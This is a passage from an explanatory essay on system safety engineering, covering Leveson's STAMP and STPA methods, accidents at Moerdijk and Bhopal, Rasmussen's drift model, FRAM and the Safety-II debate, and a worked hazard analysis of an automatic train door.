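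Leveson says that the protection devices worked as designed and that nothing physical failed until the vessels burst. The device on the flare pipe supports her general argument, because it enforced one sensible constraint (keep liquid out) by violating another (let gas escape). But the evidence doesn't fully support her claim that nothing failed. The flare pipe had closed and reopened earlier that evening, and an automatic reset should have followed the second closure too. In her longer analysis, Leveson reports that the Safety Board could not explain the missing reset, and she advises a close look at the software. The 2026 paper counts the missing reset among the plant's design decisions but gives no new evidence for that. Something may have failed before the vessels burst, although the relief valves would have been too small for the reaction even if the reset had happened.

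### What people at Moerdijk believed

In hindsight, the operators made several serious mistakes. They added heat when the reactor was already heating dangerously, left the flare pipe closed and did not stop the process. A CAST analysis examines what they knew at the time. Both the panel operator and his team leader had experience of normal production, but neither had restarted the unit after a change of catalyst, which happened only once every three or four years. The screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising, and at about 21:30 the operator added heat because he thought the reactors were warming too slowly. Alarms and fluctuations had been normal in earlier restarts. The alarm for high reactor temperature sounded only 23 seconds before the explosion.

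The automatic control system could have helped, but engineers had set it up for normal production, so the crew had to control the heating by hand. The design data limited heating to 30°C per hour. The work instructions left out this limit, and the crew and a process engineer agreed on 50°C per hour. Operators could not understand the designers' manual, so they had written the instructions by adapting the 2011 version, which was based on one from 2007.

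The required nitrogen flow had also disappeared from the instructions, because nobody considered it critical. The designers had calculated that the reactor needed 475 kilograms per hour, and on the night of the accident it received 240. Shell later found that it needed about 1,700, so even an operator who followed the original design would have supplied far too little.

Everyone, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. In 1977 Shell had heated ethylbenzene to 130°C with the catalyst it then used and found no reaction. According to the 2026 paper, nobody did any further testing as the catalyst changed. The CAST analysis, however, reports that Shell compared catalysts from three manufacturers in 1999 and 2000, mainly under normal production conditions and without ethylbenzene. In 2011 the chosen supplier changed its manufacturing process, and the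 pellets then contained considerably more of a reactive form of chromium. The supplier did not point this out because the pellets still met the agreed specification, although a careful reader could have worked it out from the safety sheet. Shell's risk screening in 2014 assumed that the new pellets would behave like the old ones and included no laboratory tests.

The supplier could not have judged whether its pellets were safe without knowing the details of Shell's reactor. Shell knew its reactor and had received warnings. A runaway reaction had occurred at Moerdijk in 1999, a month after the unit first started. In 2010 a Shell plant of the same design in Nanhai, China, had a runaway during heating that reached temperatures hundreds of degrees above what the Moerdijk reactors were designed for. The operators there suspected ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak. More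 feedback would not necessarily have helped, because the investigators interpreted the evidence they had in a way that left the old belief intact.

Managers at Moerdijk had a procedure for assessing the risks of changes, but nobody applied it to the changes in heating rate and nitrogen flow. A company safety report from 2000 required experienced operators for start-ups, but managers assigned a crew without that experience. They also judged the safety of the process largely by the falling number of leaks, which could not reveal a reaction that nobody expected.

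Dutch regulators had little time and few inspectors. They mainly checked that companies had the right procedures on paper, and spot-checked whether anyone followed them. Shell Moerdijk ranked highest for risk among the 72 companies in its province covered by the major-accident rules, but its safety management earned one of the best scores. Under the inspection policy, a good score could mean less supervision. The regulators' confidence in Shell could therefore reduce the feedback they needed to discover that their confidence was misplaced.

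### Three levels of cause

Leveson sorts the causes of an accident into three levels. The first is *what* happened, such as gas building up in the reactor. The second is *who* and *how*, the conditions that led directly to those events, such as a relief valve that was too small or an operator who added heat. The third is *why* those conditions existed. At Moerdijk the reasons include managers who did not enforce the procedure for changes, an organisation that learned little from earlier incidents, and overconfidence about start-ups.

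The levels describe how far an explanation goes, not ranks in the company. A designer's overconfidence belongs on the third level even if the designer has no staff. Leveson expects repairs at this level to prevent the widest range of accidents. A bigger relief valve protects one reactor, while a working procedure for changes might have caught the new catalyst and the missing nitrogen figure, and might catch later problems too. That is plausible, but "complacency" also turns up in so many accidents partly because the word is so broad. A third-level finding is useful to an engineer only when it is specific enough to act on, for example that somebody must retest the catalyst whenever its composition changes.

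### Risk without probabilities

Engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a loss by its severity. Suppose an explosion would cost €500 million and analysts expect one every million years. The risk is then €500 a year. A small leak that happens annually and costs €10,000 is a greater risk by this measure, so managers would deal with the leak first.

In the 2026 paper, Leveson instead defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints. Moerdijk shows why. Shell's analysts knew that an ethylbenzene explosion would be devastating, but they left it out of their calculations because they thought it highly unlikely. That estimate repeated the mistake in their process model, which was the belief that the reaction was impossible. Under Leveson's definition, an analyst would look at what could stop a runaway during heating. There were too few temperature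 sensors to find a hot spot, no automatic shutdown for a rapid rise in pressure, and no limits on heating in the instructions. An analyst could have seen these weaknesses without estimating a probability.

An analyst who was certain that the reaction could not happen might have dismissed that question too. Leveson's definition protects against such mistakes only if the analyst insists on controls for hazards that everyone considers impossible, and those controls cost money. Probability is also hard to leave out altogether, since a relief valve that opens 999 times in 1,000 is a stronger control than one that opens 99 times in 100. The analyst also has to assess severity separately, because two plants can have identical controls even if only one of them is next to a school. The definition is most useful for finding weak controls, and it is much less help to a manager who has to choose between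 two repairs.

### Objections to the model

Leveson writes that all accidents have the same root cause, an inadequate control structure. A sceptic could object that if every loss proves the controls were inadequate, no accident could count against her STAMP model, and "inadequate control" means little more than "something went wrong".

This is a fair criticism of the general statement, which Leveson uses to discourage investigators from looking for a single root cause. The detailed claims in a CAST analysis are easier to test. For example, the claim that Shell's engineers thought an ethylbenzene explosion was impossible could have been false, but the Safety Board's interviews confirmed it. Whether Moerdijk's safety managers knew about the Nanhai incident is also a factual question, which Leveson lists for investigators because she could not find the answer in the accident report.

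Hindsight is hard to remove from accident analysis. Leveson's remedy is to ask why each decision made sense to the person who made it. This is a good protection against blaming operators unfairly, but the analyst still knows the outcome. After an explosion in which low nitrogen flow played a part, the missing nitrogen figure stands out from the instructions' other omissions. Someone has to use the model before an accident to show that it helps analysts identify the important omissions.

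For Moerdijk, Leveson also had to guess parts of the control structure from her general knowledge of the industry, and she concedes that her version "almost surely does not match" Shell's. She argues that this matters little because somebody should have each of the responsibilities she lists. Her argument is reasonable if the aim is to recommend improvements, but the guesswork weakens her explanation of this accident. For example, she lists unsafe control actions by a corporate safety department that the accident report never mentions. Other methods have similar trouble when the analyst has only a finished report. STEP arranges events on a timeline, and the Joint Research Centre (2018), the European Commission's research service, warns that applying it to a finished report alone can leave many questions about when things happened and what caused them.

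A different objection is that organisations are not engineered control loops. An engineer chooses a thermostat's goal, but a company has several goals that conflict. Its employees may also have a reason to misreport problems, because they can suffer for passing on bad news. Companies also lobby the legislators who are supposed to control them.

Leveson replies that "control" includes the influence of policies, shared values and workplace culture, not just a rigid chain of command. This makes the model more realistic about organisations, but the first objection becomes harder to answer, because almost any influence on behaviour now counts as control. The model is more convincing when an investigator uses it to ask who was responsible, what they could do and how they would have known that something was wrong. An investigator who asks these questions about BP's Texas City refinery, where an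 explosion killed 15 people in 2005, finds a broken feedback channel, because the company discouraged staff from reporting safety problems to their superiors. To explain why, the investigator has to look at managers' incentives, and Leveson reports that managers put short-term profits ahead of process safety.

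## How people and organisations drift towards an accident

A plant can open with good controls and have poor ones ten years later, even if nobody decided to weaken them. *Drift* is this gradual movement towards an accident through changes that each seemed reasonable to the people who made them. Rasmussen modelled drift in his 1997 paper, and Leveson built on his model when she developed STAMP.

### Three boundaries

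Rasmussen starts with the freedom people have at work. A job has a target, such as a number of trains to run, but no instruction covers every detail of reaching it. Instructions also tend to deal with one task at a time, while workers handle several at once. People therefore vary their methods and rarely follow rules exactly. Following every rule is a form of strike among civil servants. Rasmussen compares the everyday variations to the random motion of molecules in a gas.

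Three boundaries surround the drift of people and organisations: the points beyond which the organisation runs out of money, the workload is more than the staff will accept, or the work is unsafe.

Managers ask for more output at lower cost to avoid economic failure, and staff find easier ways to do things to avoid an unacceptable workload. The way people work varies, but the variations stop being random because people keep the ones that save money or effort. Over months or years, both pressures move the normal way of working closer to the boundary of safe operation.

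People can tell when they are approaching the first two boundaries, because the accounts show a loss and tired staff know they are tired. Rasmussen's diagram has two lines for safety, one for the real boundary and one for where people think it is. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) explains that the second line is there because nobody knows exactly where the real boundary lies.

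Backup protections make the real boundary harder to see. Suppose a train has a lock on each door, a speed sensor that keeps the door motors off while the train is moving, and a driver who watches a warning lamp. A depot starts inspecting the locks less often, but no door opens between stations because the sensor still works. Technicians then make the sensor less sensitive to stop false alarms, and still no door opens. The driver, who has never seen the lamp light up between stations, stops looking at it. Everyone has evidence that their own change was harmless, but nobody knows about all three. Eventually, while the train is moving, a stray signal reaches the motor of a door with a worn lock. The sensor doesn't stop the motor, the door opens, and the driver doesn't see the lamp.

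Rasmussen found a real case of this in the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He traces the ship's poor stability to extra equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers, and its unsafe departure to time pressure, working patterns and the design of the berths. Different people controlled these factors, and none of them could see the whole situation during a day's work.

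People may use up a wider safety margin by changing how they behave. Rasmussen cites research in which road users compensated for anti-lock brakes and separate cycle paths in this way. Safety campaigns counteract the other pressures only while they continue. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people learn to cope near it, which he thinks could also make work more efficient. A driver can learn this way by feeling the tyres slip on a practice track, but it is much harder in a chemical plant, where the boundary depends on decisions in other departments and nobody can safely release gas for practice.

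### Bhopal

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant had been losing money, and the company had ordered cost cuts without considering how they might affect safety. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), Leveson describes what had gone wrong before the leak.

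| Decision or omission | Protection it removed |
|---|---|
| Switching off the refrigeration unit | Low temperatures that slow a reaction |
| Raising the temperature alarm's threshold | Early warning of a warming tank |
| Filling tanks more than half full | Spare room if a reaction began |
| Cutting maintenance | Sound valves and accurate gauges |
| Leaving critical jobs unfilled when someone was ill | People to notice and deal with trouble |
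| Reducing training and accepting lower qualifications | Knowledge of what to do |
| Cleaning filters without slip blinds, plates that block a pipe | A barrier between the cleaning work and the rest of the plant |
| Leaving faults from an audit uncorrected | Working alarms, gas scrubber and flare tower |

One change could lead to another. With the refrigeration off, the tank would have been warm enough to set off the alarm at its old threshold, so raising the threshold probably seemed a sensible way to stop useless alarms.

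In Leveson's account, the last event was a maintenance worker's failure to insert a slip blind before washing out some pipes. She argues that blaming the worker is misleading because, with the plant in this state, almost any other mistake would eventually have caused an accident. Nobody can prove this, but a similar leak had killed someone the year before. Enforcing only the rule about slip blinds would have left the tank warm and the scrubber broken.

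Union Carbide has long maintained that an employee deliberately let the water in. Even if that is true, most of the argument still holds, because refrigeration and a working scrubber could also have reduced the harm from sabotage.

Bhopal is a weaker example of a boundary that nobody could see. Auditors had reported many of the faults two years earlier, and leaving alarms broken for that long hardly seems reasonable, even locally. Leveson calls conditions there "strikingly bad" and concludes that detecting danger is not enough unless someone has a duty to act on it.

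### Ordinary variation and FRAM

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist who studies safety, approached everyday variation differently. His Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or *FRAM*, describes work as a set of *functions*, things that people or machines do. Each function has six aspects, shown here for closing a train's doors.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function? | The driver's command |
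| Output | What does it produce? | Closed doors |
| Precondition | What must be true first? | Passengers are clear of the doorway |
| Resource | What does it need or use up? | Electric power |
| Control | What guides it? | The operating rules |
| Time | When must it happen, and how fast? | Within the 30 seconds the timetable allows |

The output of one function can supply an aspect of another. Closed doors, for example, are a precondition for departure. The analyst asks how each output varies on a normal day (it may be late or imprecise, for instance) and looks for variations that could reinforce each other.

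On a crowded evening, boarding might take 20 seconds too long. The guard checks the doorway more quickly than usual before signalling that it is clear, and the driver, already late, leaves as soon as the doors close. None of this is unusual, and on most evenings one person's care makes up for another's haste. But if all three happen together, the train could leave with a passenger's coat caught in the door. Hollnagel calls this *functional resonance*, by analogy with the small, well-timed pushes that make a swing go high.

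A STAMP analyst would begin with the hazard of a train moving with someone caught in a door, then ask which controllers should prevent it. FRAM has no hierarchy of controllers, and its analyst can begin without a list of hazards. It is therefore useful for learning how people actually work, but less helpful for deciding which of many possible combinations matter. Analysts have used it in hospitals and aviation, and more recently on an AI coding agent.

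In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson classes FRAM with the linear chain-of-events models that she rejects. This seems unfair, because a FRAM diagram can contain loops and the method doesn't require anything to fail. However, an analyst who traces a single path through the diagram to a single accident will end up with something much like a chain.

### The dispute over Safety-II

Leveson's larger disagreement is with the philosophy Hollnagel calls *Safety-II*. In his 2014 book, Hollnagel describes existing practice as *Safety-I*, which defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong and looks for the causes when they do. Safety-II aims for as many things as possible to go right and studies how people achieve this by adjusting to circumstances. If one operation in 10,000 ends badly, the other 9,999 also provide evidence about how the work is done.

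Leveson replies that Safety-I is a straw man. Hollnagel writes that the usual methods assume designers can foresee everything that might go wrong, but Leveson says that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed this. She also accuses him of confusing workplace safety, such as preventing falls, with the safety of engineered systems. Her main practical objection is that Safety-II relies almost entirely on the skill of operators, whereas resilience has to be designed into the whole system. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", especially if it takes money from methods that work.

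Hollnagel answers that Safety-II should supplement existing methods, not replace them. Leveson acknowledges this but finds it puzzling after 200 pages of criticism. They disagree partly because he criticises common practice, while she defends the best of it. In health care, where Safety-II has many supporters, Lawton (2018) argues in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* that poor practice in the name of Safety-I is no reason to dismiss the approach itself.

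Leveson is right that a record of things going right can be falsely reassuring. The Bhopal plant went many days without an accident while its refrigeration was off, and each of those days would have counted as a success. But Hollnagel has a good reason to study ordinary work, because a shortcut that everyone takes won't appear in accident reports until it contributes to an accident. Leveson's own proposal for detecting drift also requires someone to compare ordinary work with what the designers expected.

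### Indicators built from assumptions

A *leading indicator* is a warning sign that appears before an accident. Companies often use general ones, such as the number of overdue repairs. According to Leveson, decades of work on indicators that suit a whole industry have produced little progress, and collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. Before NASA's Space Shuttle programme lost *Columbia* in 2003, it was gathering 600 measurements every month, and none of them helped to predict the loss.

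She proposes deriving indicators from the assumptions behind a system's hazard analysis. Engineers assume that their original models are correct, that people will build and operate the system as planned, and that later changes won't undermine either assumption. The designers of an aircraft collision warning system, for example, assumed that traffic would not exceed 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. Someone can monitor traffic density and order a new analysis if it approaches that limit. A planned change can also trigger a new analysis, as the change of catalyst at Moerdijk should have done.

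For each indicator, the analyst records the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. Deciding on the response in advance makes it harder for managers to explain away bad news. Leveson also suggests assigning the checks to people who are not under pressure to meet project deadlines.

One of her examples comes from NASA, which set up an independent authority after the *Columbia* accident to approve any departure from technical requirements. The authority protects astronauts only if engineers ask for approval, and they might stop asking if reviews take too long. Review times are therefore the indicator. Someone records them, and managers find and correct the cause of any significant rise.

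Leveson gives no threshold, so suppose that reviews take ten days at first and managers agree to act if the monthly average is at least 15 days for two months in a row. Averages of 10, 12, 15 and 17 days would trigger action at the end of the fourth month. But the average could mislead managers if engineers begin to bypass the reviewers, because the queue would get shorter and the average may fall back to ten days just as the protection is lost. Managers would therefore also need to count unreviewed changes.

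Nobody can monitor every assumption, so Leveson selects those that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely they are to fail. She concedes that critics could say plausibility is just another word for likelihood. She excludes a meteorite hitting an aircraft because it is possible but extremely improbable, so her method still relies on some judgement of probability, as does her definition of risk.

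### Evidence for drift

Rasmussen bases his claim that organisations migrate towards accidents on court reports about disasters such as Bhopal, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Leveson writes that nearly every major accident shows the same pattern in hindsight. But investigators study the places that had accidents. Companies also cut costs and tolerate shortcuts at plants that never have a major accident, and few people reconstruct those plants' histories in such detail. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether drift distinguishes dangerous plants from ordinary ones.

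Some researchers have looked for warning signs before an accident happens. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004), Leveson combines hazard analysis with a simulation of the public water system in Ontario, Canada, to explore how decisions could raise risk over time. A simulation can help identify what to monitor, but its forecasts depend on the relationships the modeller builds into it.

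Ioannis Dokas and colleagues tried a related method at a working drinking water plant. Leveson reports that they identified 43 warning signs, only six of which the staff already used. The plant added 14 to its safety management system. This is good evidence that the method finds signs managers consider useful, but not that any of those signs precedes an accident.

To test the theory, researchers could choose the assumptions and indicators first, then follow many similar plants for years. The results would support drift if safety margins shrank steadily, especially under financial pressure, and hazards were more frequent at the plants where margins shrank most. The theory would look much weaker if margins just rose and fell, or if hazards were equally common where margins held steady.

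Major accidents are too rare to be the measure of success. If each plant has a one in 1,000 chance of an accident each year, researchers following 100 plants for a decade would see about one. They would have to count less serious events, such as a tank exceeding its temperature limit, preferably from automatic records, because people under pressure may not report them.

Managers should act when an indicator worsens, but doing so may prevent the accident that would have confirmed the warning. Researchers could get around this problem by using old records. They could collect maintenance logs, staffing figures and alarm settings from plants that later had accidents and from similar plants that did not, then ask analysts who don't know which plants had accidents to rate how far each had drifted.

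## Finding hazards before an accident

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is Leveson's method for using STAMP before an accident. An analyst looks for commands that could create a hazard, then works out what might cause those commands. Engineers can start STPA from a rough design and repeat it as they add detail, whereas FMEA needs a list of components that could fail.

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* divides the work into four steps: defining the losses and hazards, drawing the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and explaining how losses could occur. Thomas has used an automatic train door to explain the procedure. His *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012) applied a formal version of the third step to the door, and *An STPA Primer* (Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, 2013) developed the example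 further.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

The analyst starts with what people want to protect and where the system's boundary lies. For the train, Thomas considers three losses: a closing door hits someone, someone falls out, or someone can't get out during an emergency. Each loss has a matching hazard and constraint.

| Hazard | Loss | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The doors close on a person in the doorway | A door injures someone | The doors must not close on a person |
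| H-2: The doors are open while the train is moving or away from a platform | Someone falls out | The doors must stay closed unless the train is standing at a platform |
| H-3: People cannot get out during an emergency | Fire or smoke harms someone inside | People must be able to leave during an emergency |

The labels let engineers trace every later result back to a loss. If a manager wants to drop a requirement to save money, the label shows which loss would become more likely. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about ten hazards, because reviewers can more easily spot a gap in a short list. They also advise against using "unsafe" in a hazard, since "the doors are in an unsafe state" gives an engineer nothing to check.

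The constraints for H-2 and H-3 conflict if the train catches fire between stations, which the analyst deals with in the third step.

### Step 2: the control structure

Next, the analyst uses the constraints to work out who has to control the doors and what information they need. The analyst then draws this control structure, with arrows pointing down for commands and up for feedback.

The door controller is at the top of the train's drawing. Four arrows run down from it to the motor that moves the door, one for each command it can give: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. Arrows run back up from a light curtain, which detects anything in the doorway, and from a force sensor, which detects someone pushing against the door. The controller also receives information from elsewhere on the train about its speed, its position at the platform and any emergency. The controller could be a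 program or a guard with a row of buttons, and the analyst would examine the commands in the same way.

To check the drawing, the analyst goes through each controller's responsibilities. A controller that must keep the doors shut while the train is moving needs a speed signal. If no arrow brings it that signal, the analyst has found a flaw before examining the commands. The analyst may also find feedback that goes to someone who can't act on it, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same motor.

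An arrow means only that a controller can send a command. The analyst does not assume that anyone receives or obeys it, and disobeying it is sometimes safer. According to Leveson and Thomas, mistakes about which arrows are commands usually do little harm. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will miss it in the third step, but should find the same problem in the fourth, which covers missing and late feedback.

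A more serious limitation is that the drawing shows who sends information to whom but not where things are, so an analyst also needs the physical plans. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that the drawing does not usually capture how close two parts are or how a fire might spread between them. A control structure for Concorde, for example, would probably not have shown that debris from a tyre could reach a fuel tank.

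### Step 3: unsafe control actions

At Moerdijk, investigators looked for unsafe control actions that had already happened. In STPA, the analyst takes each command in the drawing and looks for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. Thomas writes each result as four parts:

(S, T, CA, C)

S is the source (the controller), T is the type ("provided" or "not provided"), CA is the control action, and C is the context. For example, the door controller (S) provides (T) the command "open doors" (CA) while the train is moving (C). The handbook adds a fifth part, a link to the hazard, which is H-2 in this example.

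The context is essential because whether "open doors" is safe depends on it. If a command were dangerous in every context, nobody would include it in the design. The context must also describe the real state of the train. "While the controller wrongly believes that the train has stopped" is a possible cause of the unsafe command, so it belongs in the fourth step. An analyst who includes it in the context may overlook other reasons why the doors could open on a moving train.

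The handbook also expands the type to cover four ways in which a command can be unsafe.

| How the command is unsafe | Example for "open doors" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The train has stopped and there is an emergency | H-3 |
| The controller gives it | The train is moving | H-2 |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It comes more than X seconds after the train stops in an emergency | H-3 |
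| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The motor stops with the doors half open in an emergency | H-3 |

The last row applies only if the controller has to keep giving the command while the doors move. In *An STPA Primer*, Thomas omits that row for this door because "stop opening" is a separate command, which the analyst examines separately. Engineers have to fill in the X from other evidence, such as how quickly smoke fills a carriage.

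Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete. This is easy to accept logically, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But an analyst who uses the categories can still miss a dangerous context.

### The eight contexts

Thomas searches for contexts more methodically with a *context table*. He identifies the conditions involved in the hazards and lists every combination of their values. H-2 involves the train's motion and its position at a platform, and H-3 involves emergencies. These three variables have two values each, which gives eight contexts. The analyst judges each context twice, once for giving the command and once for withholding it.

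| Train | Doors and platform | Emergency | Giving "open doors" | Withholding "open doors" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Aligned | No | Hazardous (H-2) | Safe |
| Moving | Not aligned | No | Hazardous (H-2) | Safe |
| Moving | Aligned | Yes | Hazardous (H-2) | Safe, on an assumption |
| Moving | Not aligned | Yes | Hazardous (H-2) | Safe, on an assumption |
| Stopped | Aligned | No | Safe | Safe |
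| Stopped | Not aligned | No | Hazardous (H-2) | Safe |
| Stopped | Aligned | Yes | Safe if prompt | Hazardous (H-3) |
| Stopped | Not aligned | Yes | Safe if prompt | Hazardous (H-3) |

Giving the command is hazardous in five contexts, and withholding it is hazardous in two. In the remaining context, an ordinary stop at a platform, neither is hazardous. Withholding the command there would annoy passengers who miss their stop, but none of the three hazards covers annoyance. An analyst who wanted to prevent it would have to go back to the first step and add it to the losses.

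Reversing the hazardous entries gives constraints on the controller. Two of them are:

- The door controller must not give "open doors" while the train is moving (H-2).
- The door controller must give "open doors" within X seconds when the train is stopped and there is an emergency (H-3).

The train also has to let passengers off at stations. Adding that purpose gives a rule for when the controller should open the doors:

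train stopped AND (doors aligned with a platform OR emergency)

The assumption in the table concerns a fire on a moving train. Opening the doors would produce H-2, but keeping them closed seems to produce H-3. Thomas keeps them closed and assumes that passengers can walk into the next carriage. Leveson, Thomas and colleagues also suggest applying the brakes so that passengers can soon get out. If the carriages don't connect, the assumption is false and the conflict returns. The analyst should record the assumption, and someone should recheck it if the company buys different carriages.

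The last row has a similar problem. Thomas counts opening the doors as safe there because people have to get out, but his wording of H-2 makes any opening away from a platform a hazard. The analyst would have to reword H-2 to allow evacuations.

Software can find such conflicts. In a simplified version of Thomas's notation, HP(C) is true if giving the command in context C leads to a hazard, and HNP(C) is true if withholding it does. R(C) is true if the controller's rule requires the command. A safe rule must satisfy two conditions in every context:

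HP(C) ⇒ not R(C)

HNP(C) ⇒ R(C)

If HP and HNP are both true in the same context, the controller would have to both give and withhold the command, so no rule is safe. This check would flag three of the eight contexts, all of them emergencies, if the hazards are taken exactly as worded. A program can flag these conflicts, but engineers have to decide whether to change the design or correct the wording.

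### How the table grows

The table leaves out the doorway, which H-1 mentions. During an ordinary stop at a platform, withholding "open doors" is hazardous if the doors have closed on someone. Adding a fourth variable for whether someone is in the doorway corrects this entry but doubles the table to 16 contexts.

With n two-valued variables, there are 2ⁿ contexts, so ten variables give 1,024. The door controller has four commands, and the analyst must consider both giving and withholding each one in every context, which makes 8,192 judgements. The train example can easily have ten variables. *An STPA Primer* includes part of a table with a column for each of ten sensor readings: the light curtain, the force sensor, three speed sensors, two platform sensors, and detectors for fire, smoke and toxic gas. Software generated the table, and Thomas considers it unreasonable to ask engineers to read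 it.

Analysts avoid most of this work by starting with general variables. "Emergency" can stand for fire, smoke and gas, because the door controller's decision depends only on whether people have to get out. The ten readings then reduce to four variables, which give 16 contexts. Analysts can also merge rows. When the train is moving, withholding "open doors" is safe whatever the other three variables are, so one row replaces eight. Thomas's table for withholding the command has six rows instead of 16.

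Reducing a continuous quantity to two values also helps, provided the values cover every possibility. "Moving" and "stopped" cover every speed, but "open" and "closed" leave out a partly open door. Leveson, Thomas and colleagues leave a similar gap in an exercise on the overheated chemical reactor, listing the water valve only as open or closed.

For larger tables, the analyst can write rules and let software fill in the rows. The rule "Giving 'open doors' while the train is moving leads to H-2", for example, covers half the contexts. The software can also report contexts that no rule covers and rules that contradict each other. Thomas says analysts have completed tables with hundreds of rows from only a few rules.

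Engineers can also define the general variables in terms of sensor readings and have software expand a small table into a detailed one. For example, the doorway counts as obstructed if something blocks the light curtain or pushes the door. This saves work, but the detailed table can mislead. The ten-sensor table classes withholding the "open doors" command as safe when two speed sensors read "stopped", one reads "moving" and there is smoke, apparently because the train counts as moving if any one sensor reads "moving". If that sensor is stuck, the train is standing still with passengers shut in the smoke. The detailed table describes the train only as the controller would infer it from the sensors, so the analyst still has to ask how that description could be wrong.

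### Step 4: loss scenarios

The analyst now adds any missing motors and sensors to the drawing and works out *loss scenarios*, which describe what could cause a loss. A scenario may explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one, or why a correct command would not work.

The analyst explains an unsafe command by working backwards from it. Leveson and Thomas suggest four possible reasons: the controller has broken, its decision rule is wrong, another controller has given it a bad instruction, or its process model does not match the process. If the process model is wrong, the analyst then looks for problems in the feedback.

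**Scenario 1.** A train brakes on icy rails and its wheels lock. It is still sliding along the platform, but its speed sensors measure how fast the wheels turn, so they read zero. The controller treats the train as stopped and gives the "open doors" command. A passenger leaning on the door falls out (H-2).

Nothing has broken in this scenario. The handbook describes a similar problem in an aircraft. During a skid, the wheel speed can briefly read zero, and the automatic brakes may not engage because their controller treats the aircraft as stopped. More speed sensors on the train would not help if all the wheels they measure are sliding. One resulting requirement is that the train use a measurement independent of its wheels to confirm that it has stopped.

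The analyst keeps this scenario even if the train has locks that should hold the doors shut, because the locks may be worn. STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts include unsafe commands even when safeguards exist.

**Scenario 2.** A train with a fire on board stops in a tunnel. The controller correctly gives the "open doors" command, but the fire has cut power to the door motors, so the doors stay shut and people cannot get out (H-3).

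An analyst who stopped after the third step could miss this one, because the controller did everything right. Designers could add a handle that lets passengers open the doors by hand. But passengers would then be controllers too, so the analyst would also have to ask what happens if someone pulls the handle on a moving train.

Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake at this step is to list single causes, such as "speed sensor fails" and "loss of power". That turns the analysis into a kind of FMEA, and the analyst may miss combinations such as working sensors on sliding wheels. The analyst can stop looking for deeper causes after finding an effective remedy. If the controller can reliably detect a sliding train, it makes little difference whether ice or wet leaves caused the slide.

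This step depends heavily on the analyst's experience. In *An STPA Primer*, Leveson admits that there is much less guidance for it than for finding unsafe control actions, and that people sometimes stop before reaching it. She recommends that a small group think of causes together, but is wary of giving them a checklist because they may consider only what is on it.

Thomas has since developed a more formal approach, and reports eight years of testing in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2024). The approach is meant to give scenarios a fixed structure, much like the one for unsafe control actions, so that beginners are less likely to get stuck and reviewers can look for gaps (Thomas, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, 2025).

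### What the analyst must know first

Thomas's formal procedure starts with the hazards, the controllers, the commands each controller can give, the variables used to describe the hazards, and the values those variables can take. He expects engineers to know most of this well before they have a detailed design, which is reasonable for a train door with four commands and a few variables.

The analyst also needs to know the system's boundary. If the system contains only the doors and their controller, the doors' designers cannot choose to stop a burning train so that people can get out, because the brakes are outside the boundary.

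Once engineers have supplied this information, software can generate every combination, and the engineers only have to remove the harmless ones. Leveson says in *An STPA Primer* that applying this procedure to older tables always turned up missing entries. She also says it will miss an unsafe control action if engineers leave out a relevant condition or misjudge a row. She thinks they are less likely to leave out a condition, but gives no figures. Omitted conditions are harder for a reviewer to catch than misjudged rows, because they don't appear in the table.

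For example, the descriptions of the three train door hazards leave out which side of the train the platform is on, but passengers could fall onto the track if the doors opened on the other side. The detailed list of sensors includes one for each side, while the general variable is only "aligned" or "not aligned". An analyst who used only the general table could approve a controller that opens the doors on both sides at every station.

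The procedure also requires a list of commands short enough to examine one at a time. A door controller has such a list, but a general-purpose model that writes and runs its own programs may not.

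## How well the method finds hazards

To measure what an analyst misses with STPA, a researcher has to learn about the system's hazards from another source. If a plant has already had an accident, at least one of its hazards is known.

### A fire at a fertiliser plant

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP so far. It examined a fertiliser plant's system for removing carbon dioxide, which had both automatic and human controls. Before the plant opened, a team of specialists led by facilitators with decades of experience carried out a HAZOP, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team generated 436 actions, many of them about alarms, procedures and interlocks (devices that block dangerous operations).

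The plant had a hydrogen fire after it started up. The design should have required a valve to cut off the seal gas (gas fed into a machine's seals to prevent leaks) whenever a reactor called the methanator shut down. Nobody had written that requirement, and the HAZOP team had not noticed that it was missing.

A separate team then analysed the same system with STPA. Both teams included people with over ten years' experience of their team's method. The STPA analysts knew nothing about the fire and could use only information that existed before the plant opened, although they could ask questions raised by their analysis. Their team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time, and knew the plant less well. If the reported times are the hours each team spent working together, STPA took under a quarter of the person-hours that HAZOP did.

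Both teams found ordinary physical problems, such as a blocked valve. Only the STPA team identified the causes of the fire and the corrections that followed it. The researchers also concluded that the HAZOP team had paid too little attention to missing control logic, conflicting commands from two controllers, and operators' untested assumptions about the automation.

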